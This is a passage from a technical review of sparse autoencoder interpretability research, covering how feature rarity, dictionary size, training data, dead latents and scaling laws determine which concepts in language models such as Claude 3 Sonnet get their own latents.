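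Language could not satisfy the condition on triples for a dictionary of a million atoms. Each atom forms triples with about 500 billion pairs of other atoms. With k = 80, each occurrence of the atom covers about 3,000 of those pairs, so it would have to occur at least 160 million times to cover them all. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, so a real feature may need far fewer occurrences. Even so, 1,000 occurrences in near-identical contexts give an SAE little basis for separating a feature from its surroundings.

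The way researchers sample activations affects how much independent evidence they get. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* streams text through the language model to fill a buffer with activations, and its smaller training runs keep a random 1%, 5% or 10% of them each time the buffer fills. The run on 5 million activations therefore drew on about 500 million tokens of text, and a document with 20 occurrences of a feature would usually contribute at most one. These activations cover many more contexts than 5 million consecutive tokens would, so results at this budget may not hold for someone who has only 5 million tokens of text.

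### A theorem for unequal frequencies

There are few theorems about how the required sample grows as a feature becomes rarer. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* includes a proof that, under strong assumptions, training on any fixed share of the activations yields the same features as training on all of them. But this holds only as the number of activations goes to infinity, and in that limit even very rare features occur as many times as training requires.

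Ruetz and Schnass (2023), in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, proved a theorem that explicitly accounts for how often each atom is used. They believe it is the first in dictionary learning that does not assume all atoms are used about equally often. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan have some claim to being first, because their algorithm allows arbitrary combinations of atoms in most of the data, though it still needs a small share of samples in which all atoms are about equally common.

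The 2023 theorem assumes that exactly k atoms are active in each noiseless sample. They are chosen by flipping a differently weighted coin for each atom and keeping only the draws with exactly k heads. The motivation comes from images. *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (2020), by the same two researchers, found that when patches of a photograph were broken into wavelets, which are standard building blocks of different sizes, they used the large wavelets much more often than the small ones.

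The theorem covers two classical algorithms that alternate between codes and dictionary, like the one Agarwal and colleagues analysed. One refits the dictionary by least squares and the other takes a gradient step. The starting dictionary must either be within about 1/log m of the true one or have each estimate pointing clearly towards a different true atom. Given a fresh batch of samples each round, the algorithms then shrink the error by at least a quarter per round until it reaches the target δ. If π is the probability that the rarest atom is active, the batch size needed grows at worst as

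n ≈ log m · ρ² / δ², where ρ is proportional to k²π^(−3/2)

Squaring ρ gives π^(−3), so the bound grows as the inverse cube of the lowest frequency. If the rarest atom becomes ten times rarer, the bound rises a thousandfold.

This number is sufficient but probably far more than necessary. For a million equally common atoms with k = 80 and δ = 0.1, π is one in 12,500 and the formula gives 2.7 quadrillion samples, even without the factor of k⁴ in ρ². Schnass's earlier theorem for a similar procedure requires about 1.4 billion, up to a constant factor.

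Ruetz and Schnass call the scaling "a little too pessimistic" and trace it to one step of the proof. The algorithms average over samples, and the proof uses Bernstein's inequality to show that these averages are close to their expected values. The inequality uses the variance of one sample's contribution and its largest possible size. To keep the proof simple, they replaced the variance with the square of the largest size, which is an especially loose bound for rare atoms. Suppose a quantity equals 1/p on a share p of the samples and zero on the rest. Its largest size squared is 1/p², but its variance is only about 1/p. When p is one in a billion, the substitution overstates the variance by a factor of about a billion.

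They expect a more careful proof would reduce the requirement to log m / (δπ^(3/2)), but they did not carry it out. The table compares this with the proven bound and the simpler calculations above, for a dictionary of a million atoms, k = 80 and a target error of 0.1. The last two rows set all constants to one and leave out powers of k, so they are best for comparing growth.

| Requirement | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in 10 million | p = 1 in a billion |
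|---|---|---|---|
| 99% chance of one occurrence | 460,000 | 46 million | 4.6 billion |
| Direction by simple averaging | 790 million | 79 billion | 7.9 trillion |
| Scaling that Ruetz and Schnass expect | 4.4 billion | 4.4 trillion | 4.4 quadrillion |
| Scaling that they proved | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10³⁰ |

The averaging requirement, which grows in proportion to 1/p, is the most plausible one for a single feature. It is optimistic because it assumes that tokens are independent and that we know where the feature is active. The theorem is pessimistic both because of the variance step and because it requires recovering every atom, including rare ones that the researcher could do without. Ruetz and Schnass list convergence for most but not all atoms as future work, along with noise and atoms that tend to appear together. They also acknowledge that a random starting dictionary, which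 most SAEs use, is unlikely to meet their conditions.

### Whether a rare feature is worth a latent

A feature may not get a latent even if it occurs many times in the data. Leaving out a feature of frequency p and strength z adds about z² to the squared error on each token that contains it, so it adds about pz² to the average loss. If the dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, the loss is lowest when the latents go to the features with the largest pz². A feature on one token in a billion would need to be 100 times as strong as a feature on one token in 100,000 to affect the average loss equally.

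A rare feature also competes for latents with finer descriptions of features that already have one. If a feature is active on 1% of tokens, an extra latent that removes one ten-millionth of that feature's squared strength from the error lowers the loss as much as a latent for an equally strong one-in-a-billion feature. More data will not change this, because pz² is an average over the whole distribution of text and does not depend on n. This is consistent with the frequency threshold that Templeton and colleagues observed in their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

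Researchers who test SAEs on artificial data sometimes build this competition into their evaluation. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests SAEs with 4,096 latents on data containing 16,384 known features. Its evaluation assumes that the SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features and counts the other 12,288 as outside the dictionary.

Even a dictionary large enough to hold every feature learns the rare ones slowly. Gradient descent updates each latent's direction using an average over all tokens, and a feature contributes to that average only when it is active. The error in a feature's learned direction therefore shrinks as e^(−ηpt), where η is the learning rate, p is the fraction of tokens on which the feature is active, and t is the number of training steps. Raising η would speed up learning of the rare features but would eventually make training unstable for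 the common ones.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* that, if the codes stay fixed, the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least p_max/p_min times as long as the fastest to reduce its error by the same proportion under plain gradient descent. Here p_max and p_min are the highest and lowest feature frequencies. Adam, the usual optimiser for SAEs, rescales each update by the typical size of past gradients. In a simplified analysis near the solution, this lowers the minimum ratio to √(p_max/p_min). For frequencies from one in ten to one in a billion, the slowest part takes at least 100 million times as long as the fastest with plain gradient descent, and at least 10,000 times as long with Adam.

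This kind of slow learning comes from too few training steps rather than too few unique activations. Training repeatedly on the same activations or using a better optimiser can help, as long as the data contain enough varied occurrences of the feature.

### Tests with known features

Artificial data can separate poor optimisation from a lack of examples, because the experimenter knows every feature and when it is active. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a standard test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active per sample, and the share of samples in which each feature is active follows a power law, from 40% down to 0.05%. To make the data resemble language, they arranged 10,880 features in hierarchies, where a specific feature can be active only if its parent is, and added other correlations between features. They estimate that the feature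 directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

The standard run uses 200 million samples, in which even the rarest features occur about 100,000 times. Simply averaging those occurrences would estimate a feature's direction with an error of around 0.02, apart from any bias due to correlations. If an SAE misses these features, a shortage of examples is therefore not the reason.

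Vafaii and colleagues ran the test with 16,384 latents, one for each feature, and about 200 million samples per method. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects. A perfect score is 1. Their own method, BeFOND, finds the code for each sample in repeated steps instead of using an encoder. During these steps, active latents suppress others that overlap with them. When BeFOND updates the dictionary, it corrects for how often each latent is active, which in theory removes the disadvantage of rare features.

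The table shows averages over three runs, except for the last column, which comes from single runs. Those runs used adjusted sparsity and learning rates for three methods, along with added measures to keep latents from becoming inactive.

| Method | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter | Dead latents | F1, rarest quarter, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0 | |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2 | |
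| Mean-field with Adam | 0.85 | 0.73 | 570 | |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.64 | 0.52 | 149 | |
| Matryoshka | 0.55 | 0.41 | 5,159 | 0.85 |
| BatchTopK | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1,672 | 0.59 |
| JumpReLU | 0.33 | 0.19 | 8,092 | 0.73 |

On the rarest quarter of features, scores range from 0.19 to 0.95 with the same amount of data. JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold, left about half its latents dead in the original runs. Retuning raised its score on rare features from 0.19 to 0.73 without extra samples. Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once, improved from 0.41 to 0.85.

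Rare features are not always the hardest. Matching Pursuit, which picks a latent and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next, did slightly better on the rarest quarter of features than on all features together. When Vafaii and colleagues divided the features into fifths by frequency, BeFOND detected more in every fifth than the other methods did. Retuning helped the other methods even among the rarest features.

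BeFOND also learned faster. After 1,000 updates it scored 0.28 on the rarest quarter, higher than either of two variants based on ordinary gradients scored after 100,000. This supports the theory about learning speed, but each variant had its own settings, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the frequency correction.

Interference matters separately from frequency. A standard SAE encoder computes each latent from one weighted sum of the activation. Vafaii and colleagues proved that this generally cannot give the exact probability that a feature is present when directions overlap. In their example, a wet lawn could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes much more likely, and the probability that the sprinkler was on falls from 29% to 3%. The best standard encoder gave 14% before and 6% after.

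A further set of runs with 4,096 latents packed the same number of features into fewer dimensions to increase their overlap. Going from 768 dimensions to 256 lowered the average cosine between BatchTopK latents and their matched features from 0.73 to 0.49. BeFOND's average stayed at about 0.80 down to 384 dimensions. In a separate comparison at 256 dimensions, letting BeFOND's latents suppress one another raised the average cosine from 0.28 to 0.69.

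These experiments show that SAEs can miss features even with ample data, as Chen and colleagues' algorithm did in the simulation when some features were only a few times rarer than the rest. They don't test learning from scarce data, because even the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench occurs about 100,000 times, and no method in the comparison had to learn a feature from 40 examples. A feature that appears on one token in a billion would need 100 trillion tokens to occur 100,000 times.

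## Which concepts get a latent of their own

In theory, a dictionary too small to hold every feature should represent common features rather than equally strong rare ones. Templeton and colleagues tested this by searching dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet for latents dedicated to particular places, animals, foods and chemical elements. Frequent concepts almost always had one, and very rare concepts usually did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the team used this trend to estimate how large a dictionary and how much data a very rare concept would need.

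### The Claude 3 Sonnet survey

To look for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human judged whether, according to any of the explanations, the concept or some part of it was the most important thing about the latent. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists just barely counted if its explanation included "especially" Feynman, but not if it included "such as" Feynman.

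The paper also lists the five latents in the largest dictionary that are most active on "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", which shows the kind of latents the judge had to assess. The most active one responds to the Golden Gate Bridge itself and clearly counts as a dedicated latent. Another responds to landmarks such as Machu Picchu and clearly does not count. The other three respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", and to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges.

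Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents in the 34-million-latent dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs.

For a more precise test, they took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with single-word names that have few other common meanings and that range from common to very rare. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAE's training data. In all three dictionaries, the chance that a concept had its own latent rose along an S-shaped curve with the logarithm of its frequency. The frequency at which a concept was likely to have its own latent was roughly the same in all four categories.

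The chance that a concept had its own latent passed 50% at a concept frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. Multiplying the frequencies by the number of alive latents made the curves for the three dictionaries approximately overlap. In the table, this value is calculated from the share of dead latents, which never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary size | Dead | Alive latents | One over alive latents | Mentions per billion tokens at that frequency |
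|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 in 1.03 million | 970 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 370 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 85 |

A concept mentioned by name about once in 12 million tokens had roughly an even chance of getting its own latent in the largest dictionary. That dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but the frequency needed for an even chance is only about 11 times lower, because most of the extra latents were dead.

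### Predictions for rarer concepts

Templeton and colleagues concluded, first, that if the threshold stays near one over the number of alive latents, a concept present once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. The survey supports this rule in only three dictionaries, with between 1 million and 12 million alive latents, so the prediction extends it to a dictionary about 85 times as large as the largest one tested. Even at that size, the concept would have only an even chance of getting a latent.

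Dictionaries of that size may be necessary to cover what the model has learned. In the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah, who leads the company's interpretability research, wrote that Claude has learned about small coffee shops and street corners for which the dictionary has no latents. He estimated that the model has at least 100 times as many features as the roughly 13 million the dictionary had resolved, and probably more. That would be over a billion features, most of them very rare.

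The other conclusion concerns data. Suppose an SAE must see a feature K times to learn it. A dictionary with N alive latents reaches down to features of frequency 1/N, which occur n/N times in n tokens. Setting n/N equal to K gives

n = KN

so the data requirement grows in proportion to the number of features learned. With K = 1,000, it would take 12 billion tokens to learn 12 million features and a trillion to learn a billion. Templeton and colleagues did not propose a value for K. The simple averaging calculation for k = 80 and an error of 0.1 gave 7,900 occurrences, which would raise these figures to about 95 billion and 7.9 trillion.

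The survey gives less support to the data rule than to the size rule, because it never varied the amount of data at a fixed dictionary size. A rare concept could be missing because the dictionary used its latents for more common things, or because the SAE was trained on too few examples to learn it. More text would lower the threshold only in the second case. If larger dictionaries also train on proportionally more data, both explanations predict a threshold that falls in inverse proportion to dictionary size, so the overlapping curves are consistent with either.

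K may also vary with scale. A larger dictionary has to separate concepts that are more alike, which requires more accurate directions and so more occurrences. Very rare concepts may also appear in only a few documents, where each occurrence adds less information. But a larger dictionary explains more of the other activity on each token, which reduces interference and could lower K. The proportional rule holds only if these effects roughly cancel. In the researchers' runs, the number of training steps that gave the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget grew somewhat more slowly than the number of latents. However, the lowest loss may not give the best coverage of rare concepts.

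### How Zipf's law leads to the proportional rule

Templeton and colleagues suggest, as speculation, that the threshold may be connected to Zipf's law. This is a common pattern in which the frequency of the r-th most common item is inversely proportional to its rank:

p(r) = C/r

where C is a constant. The millionth most common concept is then ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. If a dictionary with m alive latents covers exactly the m most common concepts, the rarest one it covers has frequency C/m. Doubling m halves this frequency. A threshold slightly below 1/m corresponds to C slightly below 1.

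*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) showed that the best use of m latents is to give one to each of the m most common features, if every feature is either fully present or absent, all features are equally strong, and their directions are perpendicular.

The rule can fail if common features keep taking latents for finer descriptions, as a feature that varies around a circle can. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single such feature took so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. They could not determine whether real SAEs behave this way. The 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* shows a milder version of the problem in real SAEs, where larger dictionaries contain both latents for new information and finer versions of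 latents that smaller dictionaries already had. If the finer versions take a growing share of the latents, a dictionary with a billion alive latents will not reach concepts as rare as one in a billion.

The predictions also depend on how quickly frequency falls with rank. If it falls as r^(−s), the frequency threshold for m latents is proportional to m^(−s). The dictionary size needed for a concept of frequency p then grows as p^(−1/s), and the data needed for the rarest covered concept to appear K times grows as m^s. The dictionary size is proportional to 1/p, and the data to m, only when s = 1.

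Michaud and colleagues offer two rough ways to estimate s. First, they measured how often latents fire in two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection trained on the Gemma 2 models. Between the 100th and 10,000th most active latents, the frequency fell with s = 0.74 in an SAE with 16,000 latents and s = 0.57 in one with 32,000. They also considered the rate at which language models improve with size, which would imply s between 1.07 and 1.34, but they call this guide highly speculative.

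| s | Increase in dictionary size for a concept 10 times rarer | Increase in data for a dictionary 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 57 times | 3.7 times |
| 0.74 | 22 times | 5.5 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1.34 | 5.6 times | 22 times |

They instead take the Gemma Scope slopes as evidence that s is about 1.5 to 1.7. This seems to be a mistake, because their model defines the frequency exponent as 1 + α and they assign the measured slopes to α alone. In any case, a latent's firing rate may differ from the frequency of the underlying feature. The Claude survey is better evidence for named concepts, since it measured the threshold directly and found it close to proportional over an 11-fold range of alive latents.

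### What the word counts miss

The survey searched for each name with a space on either side. This counts the verb "lead" as the metal and misses any name followed by a comma or full stop. It also misses translations and passages that describe something without naming it. Missing the same share of mentions for every concept would only change the constant in the rule, but if the search misses a larger share for some kinds of concept, thresholds from one category may not apply to another.

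Latents fire on more than exact names. The one for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages and, more weakly, to other San Francisco landmarks. "One in 12 million" therefore describes how often the text contains the name, and the feature itself may be considerably more common. A latent that fired only once in 12 million tokens would have a 43% chance of never firing in the 10-million-token sample and being counted as dead, but most latents near the threshold probably fire more often. If firing rates followed Zipf's law, with just under 300 latents active per token, the rarest of 12 million latents would fire on roughly one token in 600,000.

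Word counts are even less suitable for abstract concepts. Someone can deceive a friend in a story that never uses the word "deceive", and an article about deception can use it many times without anyone being deceived. Abstract concepts are not necessarily rare, since the smallest Claude dictionary already had latents for secrecy, inner conflict and errors in code. Features for abstract concepts may also differ in strength from those for names, which would shift the threshold. The thresholds for elements and vegetables were similar, but this is weak evidence about the threshold for a model's intention to mislead its user.

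Human labels avoid the problem of counting words. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used bird photographs that people had labelled with visible traits. Very few showed purple underparts, and the paper attributes the SAE's failure to learn a dedicated latent for that trait to its rarity. The paper also warns that larger dictionaries produce more matches by chance, since even an untrained SAE scores higher when it has more latents. This is less of a concern for the Claude survey because it examined five latents per concept at every dictionary size.

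If frequency alone determined which abstract concepts get latents, those found in the smallest Claude dictionary should reappear in the largest, perhaps in a more specific form. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* informally compared the safety-related latents Anthropic listed for each dictionary. Of the 22 listed for the smallest, only 7 had related versions on the largest dictionary's list. But a reader replied that the lists were probably incomplete, so the other 15 may exist in the largest dictionary without being listed.

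### Frequency in the model's training and in the SAE's

Claude 3 Sonnet and its SAEs were trained on very similar mixtures of text, so a concept that is rare in the model's data is usually rare in the SAEs' data too. Templeton and colleagues therefore could not tell which of the two frequencies mattered for whether a concept gets its own latent. Different SAE data could help if the SAE missed a direction the model has, but no amount of SAE training will find a direction the model never learned.

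Some evidence suggests that the model's own training data affects which concepts get a latent. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) used models with public training data to test whether a linear map could turn the representation of a country into that of its capital, and likewise for other factual relations. Such a map was very likely to exist once a relation's pairs appeared together often enough in the training text, even early in training. This is a different test from finding a single direction for a concept, but it suggests that rare knowledge is less likely to take a linear form. Claude can list the London boroughs, but those missing from the dictionary may still lack directions of their own in the middle layer.

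The September 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, whose 34-million-latent SAE dictionary had few latents specific to biological weapons. After the researchers added synthetic text on the subject to the SAE's training data, they found latents for modifying pathogens and dispersing viral particles. The model itself had not changed, so it must already have represented something about these subjects, and the original SAE data was at least part of the problem. Anthropic calls the result preliminary and does not say how much text was added.

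*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compared four SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, trained on either web text or chat logs and on either the base or the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a small language model. It measured how well each SAE could reconstruct the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in the chat model. The SAE trained on the base model with chat data did better than the one trained on the chat model with web text. The post suggests that harmful requests are too rare in web text to justify one of about 32,000 latents. The result comes from one small model, with a single SAE per combination. Because the two versions of the model share most of their training, the comparison also does not test how often a concept must appear in the model's own training data.

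These results support an objection that a reader raised under *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. The reader argued that SAEs find the features present in their own training data, so a concept that is rare on the internet does not necessarily require an enormous dictionary. If a concept makes up one token in a billion of web text but one in a million of the SAE's training data, the SAE needs about a million alive latents under the survey's rule, instead of a billion. This only works if the model already has a direction for the concept.

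### Concepts without a dedicated latent

A dictionary can represent a concept that has no latent of its own by combining other latents. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a dictionary could represent New York City by activating one latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state. New York City would count as missing in the survey, even though the reconstructed activation might contain all the relevant information. The 60% figure for London boroughs counts only those with their own latent, so it probably understates what the dictionary can represent.

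Anthropic's July update found some evidence that several latents together represent a broad topic. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant certain concepts were to 160,000 short passages, then checked how often the matching latents fired on the relevant passages. They concluded that no latent fully matched the broad concept they had associated with it, but they were unsure whether other latents accounted for all the gaps. They could not test the Golden Gate Bridge concept because about 20 million tokens of text contained too few passages about it.

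A combination of general latents may be good enough for reconstruction, but it is less useful for detecting one particular concept. The user must know which latents to combine, and the combination may not be specific to that concept. In the New York example, the same two latents would also fire for Buffalo.

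## How extra latents are spent as dictionaries grow

When a dictionary grows, some of the extra latents represent rarer concepts, others divide up features that already had latents, and others never fire. Part of the activation stays unexplained at every size researchers have tried. More data helps with only some of these problems.

### The cost of a larger dictionary

An SAE has about 2md weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each activation, or 12md in total. For m = 1,000,000 and d = 4,096, this is about 49 billion operations, roughly three times what an 8-billion-parameter language model needs to process the same token. If every training step uses the same number of activations, the compute for a run is proportional to the number of latents times the number of steps. Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips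 inactive latents everywhere except in the encoder's first multiplication. This reduces compute by up to a factor of six, but compute still grows with the number of latents times the number of steps.

A fixed amount of compute can train a large dictionary for fewer steps or a smaller one for more. To choose between them, researchers use scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of small training runs and used to predict those of larger ones. In a scaling-law study in the April 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic trained SAEs on activations from a four-layer model, varying the number of latents and training steps, and recorded which combination gave the lowest loss for each amount of compute.

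Templeton and colleagues did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet. The loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. As compute increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps, and so faster than the amount of data. They used this trend to set the length of the 34-million-latent run, but warned that the trend might change at higher compute budgets.

The exponents relating compute to the number of latents and training steps were not published, so this example assumes 0.55 for latents and 0.45 for steps. With a hundred times the compute, the dictionary would have 12.6 times the latents but only 7.9 times the training data, or 37% fewer activations per latent. The new latents tend to represent rarer concepts, so they would have fewer examples to learn from than the rarest latents in the smaller dictionary.

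The lowest loss is also a weak guide to the best split between number of latents and training time. Anthropic mentions cases where halving the number of latents and training twice as long changed the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty by less than 1%, while L0 fell by 30%. Dictionaries with almost the same loss can evidently be quite different, and the loss is no basis for choosing the one that covers rare concepts better.

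If data instead has to grow in proportion to latents, compute grows with the square of the dictionary size. Going from 12 million learned features to a billion would then take about 7,000 times the compute.

### Training until the loss stops falling

Gao and colleagues doubted that SAEs should be compared at equal compute. People use a language model for its predictions, which the loss measures directly, but they use an SAE for its latents. A larger dictionary also has more ways to describe each activation, so it reaches a given error more easily. In their 2024 experiments, they therefore also trained each SAE until its error stopped improving.

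The number of tokens needed to reach convergence grew as m^0.6 for GPT-2 small and m^0.65 for GPT-4, where m is the number of latents. At the GPT-4 rate, a dictionary ten times larger needs 4.5 times as many tokens, so the tokens per latent fall by 55%. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend must break eventually, because the tokens per latent would approach zero. Rare features barely affect the average error, so the error can level off well before the rarest latents stop changing. The exponent of 0.65 is therefore weak evidence of how much data a dictionary needs to cover rare features. The team lacked the compute to train the 16-million-latent dictionary to convergence.

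For GPT-4, the share of variation that a converged dictionary misses follows

error = a · m^(−b) + e

where a, b and e depend on k, the number of active latents per token. The constant e is the error that would remain in an infinitely large dictionary. Adding it made the fit substantially better. The values below come from the published coefficients.

| k | Exponent b | Remaining error e | Increase in latents that halves the rest |
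|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 71 times |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 23 times |
| 512 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 12 times |

A higher k improves reconstruction in every column, but in GPT-2 small the latents at k = 512 matched known concepts less well. The law does not cover the 16-million-latent dictionary, and it fails when k approaches d.

*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* fitted a newer formula in 2026 that separates dictionary size from data:

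explained variance = 0.760 − A · m^(−a) − B · N^(−b)

Here N is an effective number of activations, which gives repeats less weight than new ones. The fit covers dictionaries of 16,000 to 128,000 latents on Llama-3.1-8B, with k = 32. At the largest training budget, three successive doublings of the dictionary raised explained variance by 2.8, 2.2 and 1.7 percentage points, to a maximum of 0.720. The ceiling of 0.760 is extrapolated from these shrinking gains. It is close to the 0.80 that the GPT-4 law implies at the same k, although the models, layers and fitting methods differ. Both laws predict that a fifth to a quarter of the variance remains unexplained at this sparsity, however large the dictionary and the dataset.

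### Latents that never fire

In the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, from smallest to largest, 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead. About 22 million latents in the largest dictionary therefore used compute but represented nothing. If a latent outputs zero on every token, its encoder weights receive no gradient, so training on more text alone will usually not revive it.

Latents can die for several reasons. In February 2024, Anthropic blamed the L1 penalty, which pushes a latent's strength down every time it fires. If the latent has not yet learned a useful direction, nothing offsets this push, and it eventually stops firing. In a TopK SAE, a latent also dies if it never ranks among the k strongest on any token.

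The shape of the activations matters too. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied activations with a large constant offset. Each latent's initial reading is the sum of a fixed part, which comes from the average activation μ, and a part that varies between tokens. If the fixed part is very negative, no token can make the latent fire. They measured the size of the offset by γ, the length of μ divided by the overall size of the variation around it. For a ReLU encoder tested on 100,000 tokens, the predicted share of latents that are dead before training begins is

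Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about one in 100,000 for γ = 1 and 39% for γ = 15, roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold3. Competition in a TopK SAE raised AlphaFold3's initial rate to 98%, and subtracting the average activation before training cut it to under 5%. Without this step, long training was a poor substitute. At high γ, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

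An offset is probably not the main explanation for Claude, because Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried. However, their dictionaries were far smaller than Anthropic's, and other studies find that death rates in language models rise with dictionary size. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) examined layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B with 32 active latents per token. As the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of dead latents rose from 1.6% to 17% in the residual stream and from 85% to 94% in the attention output. The attention output has about 2,350 effective dimensions, compared with 3,660 for the residual stream. Simon and colleagues describe a likely mechanism, in which most randomly initialised latents cannot rank among the top k when most of the variation lies along a few directions.

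Better training can add more live latents than a larger dictionary does. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, tripling the dictionary for Qwen3-8B from about 16,000 to 49,000 latents raised the share of dead latents from 77% to 89%, so the number of live latents grew only from about 3,700 to 5,200. A 16,000-latent SAE that scored latents by the angle between vectors, ignoring their length, had about 11,800 live latents. These runs used only 50 million tokens, and the gap might narrow with longer training.

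Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their 16-million-latent dictionary, where they used two. They started each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder column, so that the latent initially detects the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. They also added an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which trains latents that have been inactive for 10 million tokens. For each activation, the few hundred of these latents that respond most are trained to reconstruct what the main dictionary missed. AuxK added about 10% to the compute required.

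Anthropic's April 2024 training recipe left less than 1% of latents dead in smaller runs, but when Templeton and colleagues used essentially the same recipe, 65% of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead. In January 2025, Anthropic described two additions. The first is a small penalty that pushes silent latents towards the firing threshold. The second sets the initial biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each token at the start of training. The team considered both important for avoiding dead latents but had not tested every part of the recipe separately.

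Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in synthetic tests that some latents counted as dead do fire, but very rarely. If a concept appears on one token in a billion, AuxK would usually treat its latent as dead and train it on other things, which could pull the latent away from the concept. Gao and colleagues say that one in 10 million is in some sense the lowest firing rate their setup permits, so a dictionary meant for rarer concepts would need a longer window before a latent counts as dead.

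### Dividing latents between features

Even if every latent is alive, the loss may favour using many of them on one common feature. Michaud and colleagues modelled this as a budgeting problem. Let feature i be active on a share pᵢ of tokens, and let Lᵢ(mᵢ) be the average loss it causes on those tokens when it has mᵢ latents. If each latent serves one feature and different features occupy perpendicular parts of the space, the total loss is

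p₁L₁(m₁) + p₂L₂(m₂) + p₃L₃(m₃) + …, with m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + … = m

The best dictionary is the split of m that makes this sum smallest.

Consider a feature that is either fully on or off. When it is on, the loss is 1 without a latent and λ, the sparsity penalty, with one. Further latents don't reduce the loss. The first latent for feature i therefore lowers the expected loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), where pᵢ is the feature's frequency, so the best dictionary of m latents covers the m most frequent features. If the i-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the loss that a larger dictionary can still remove shrinks as m^(−α). This would explain why SAE losses follow power laws.

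Actual training may not find the best split. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on artificial data whose features had unequal frequencies recovered almost only the most frequent ones, as the model predicts. But when all 3,200 features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained 67% of the variance even though only three features had a latent close to them.

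The best split changes if a common feature has more than one dimension. A feature that varies continuously along a curve or surface, such as the circle of weekdays, is called a feature manifold. Four latents, two for each axis, are enough to reconstruct any point on a circle. A larger SAE can instead use each latent for a short arc, which lowers the sparsity penalty because fewer latents are active at a time. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on a circle and found that adding latents to tile it this way kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens.

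Suppose that the loss on every feature falls as mᵢ^(−β). One more latent for feature i then saves an amount proportional to pᵢmᵢ^(−(1+β)). In the best split this saving is equal for all features that have latents, so mᵢ is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)). When α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to m. When β is smaller, it grows only as

m^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05 the exponent is 0.7, and ten times the latents find five times the features.

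The same allocation explains why a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features in the simulation by Michaud and colleagues. The most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either on or off, with α = 0.5. Take β = 0.05 and suppose 97 million latents already cover the manifold. One more would reduce the manifold's loss by about 0.05 × (97 million)^(−1.05), or one part in 5 billion. That still reduces total loss more than using the latent for an on-or-off feature that is over 5 billion times rarer than the manifold. With these frequencies, features become that rare at about the 2.9-millionth.

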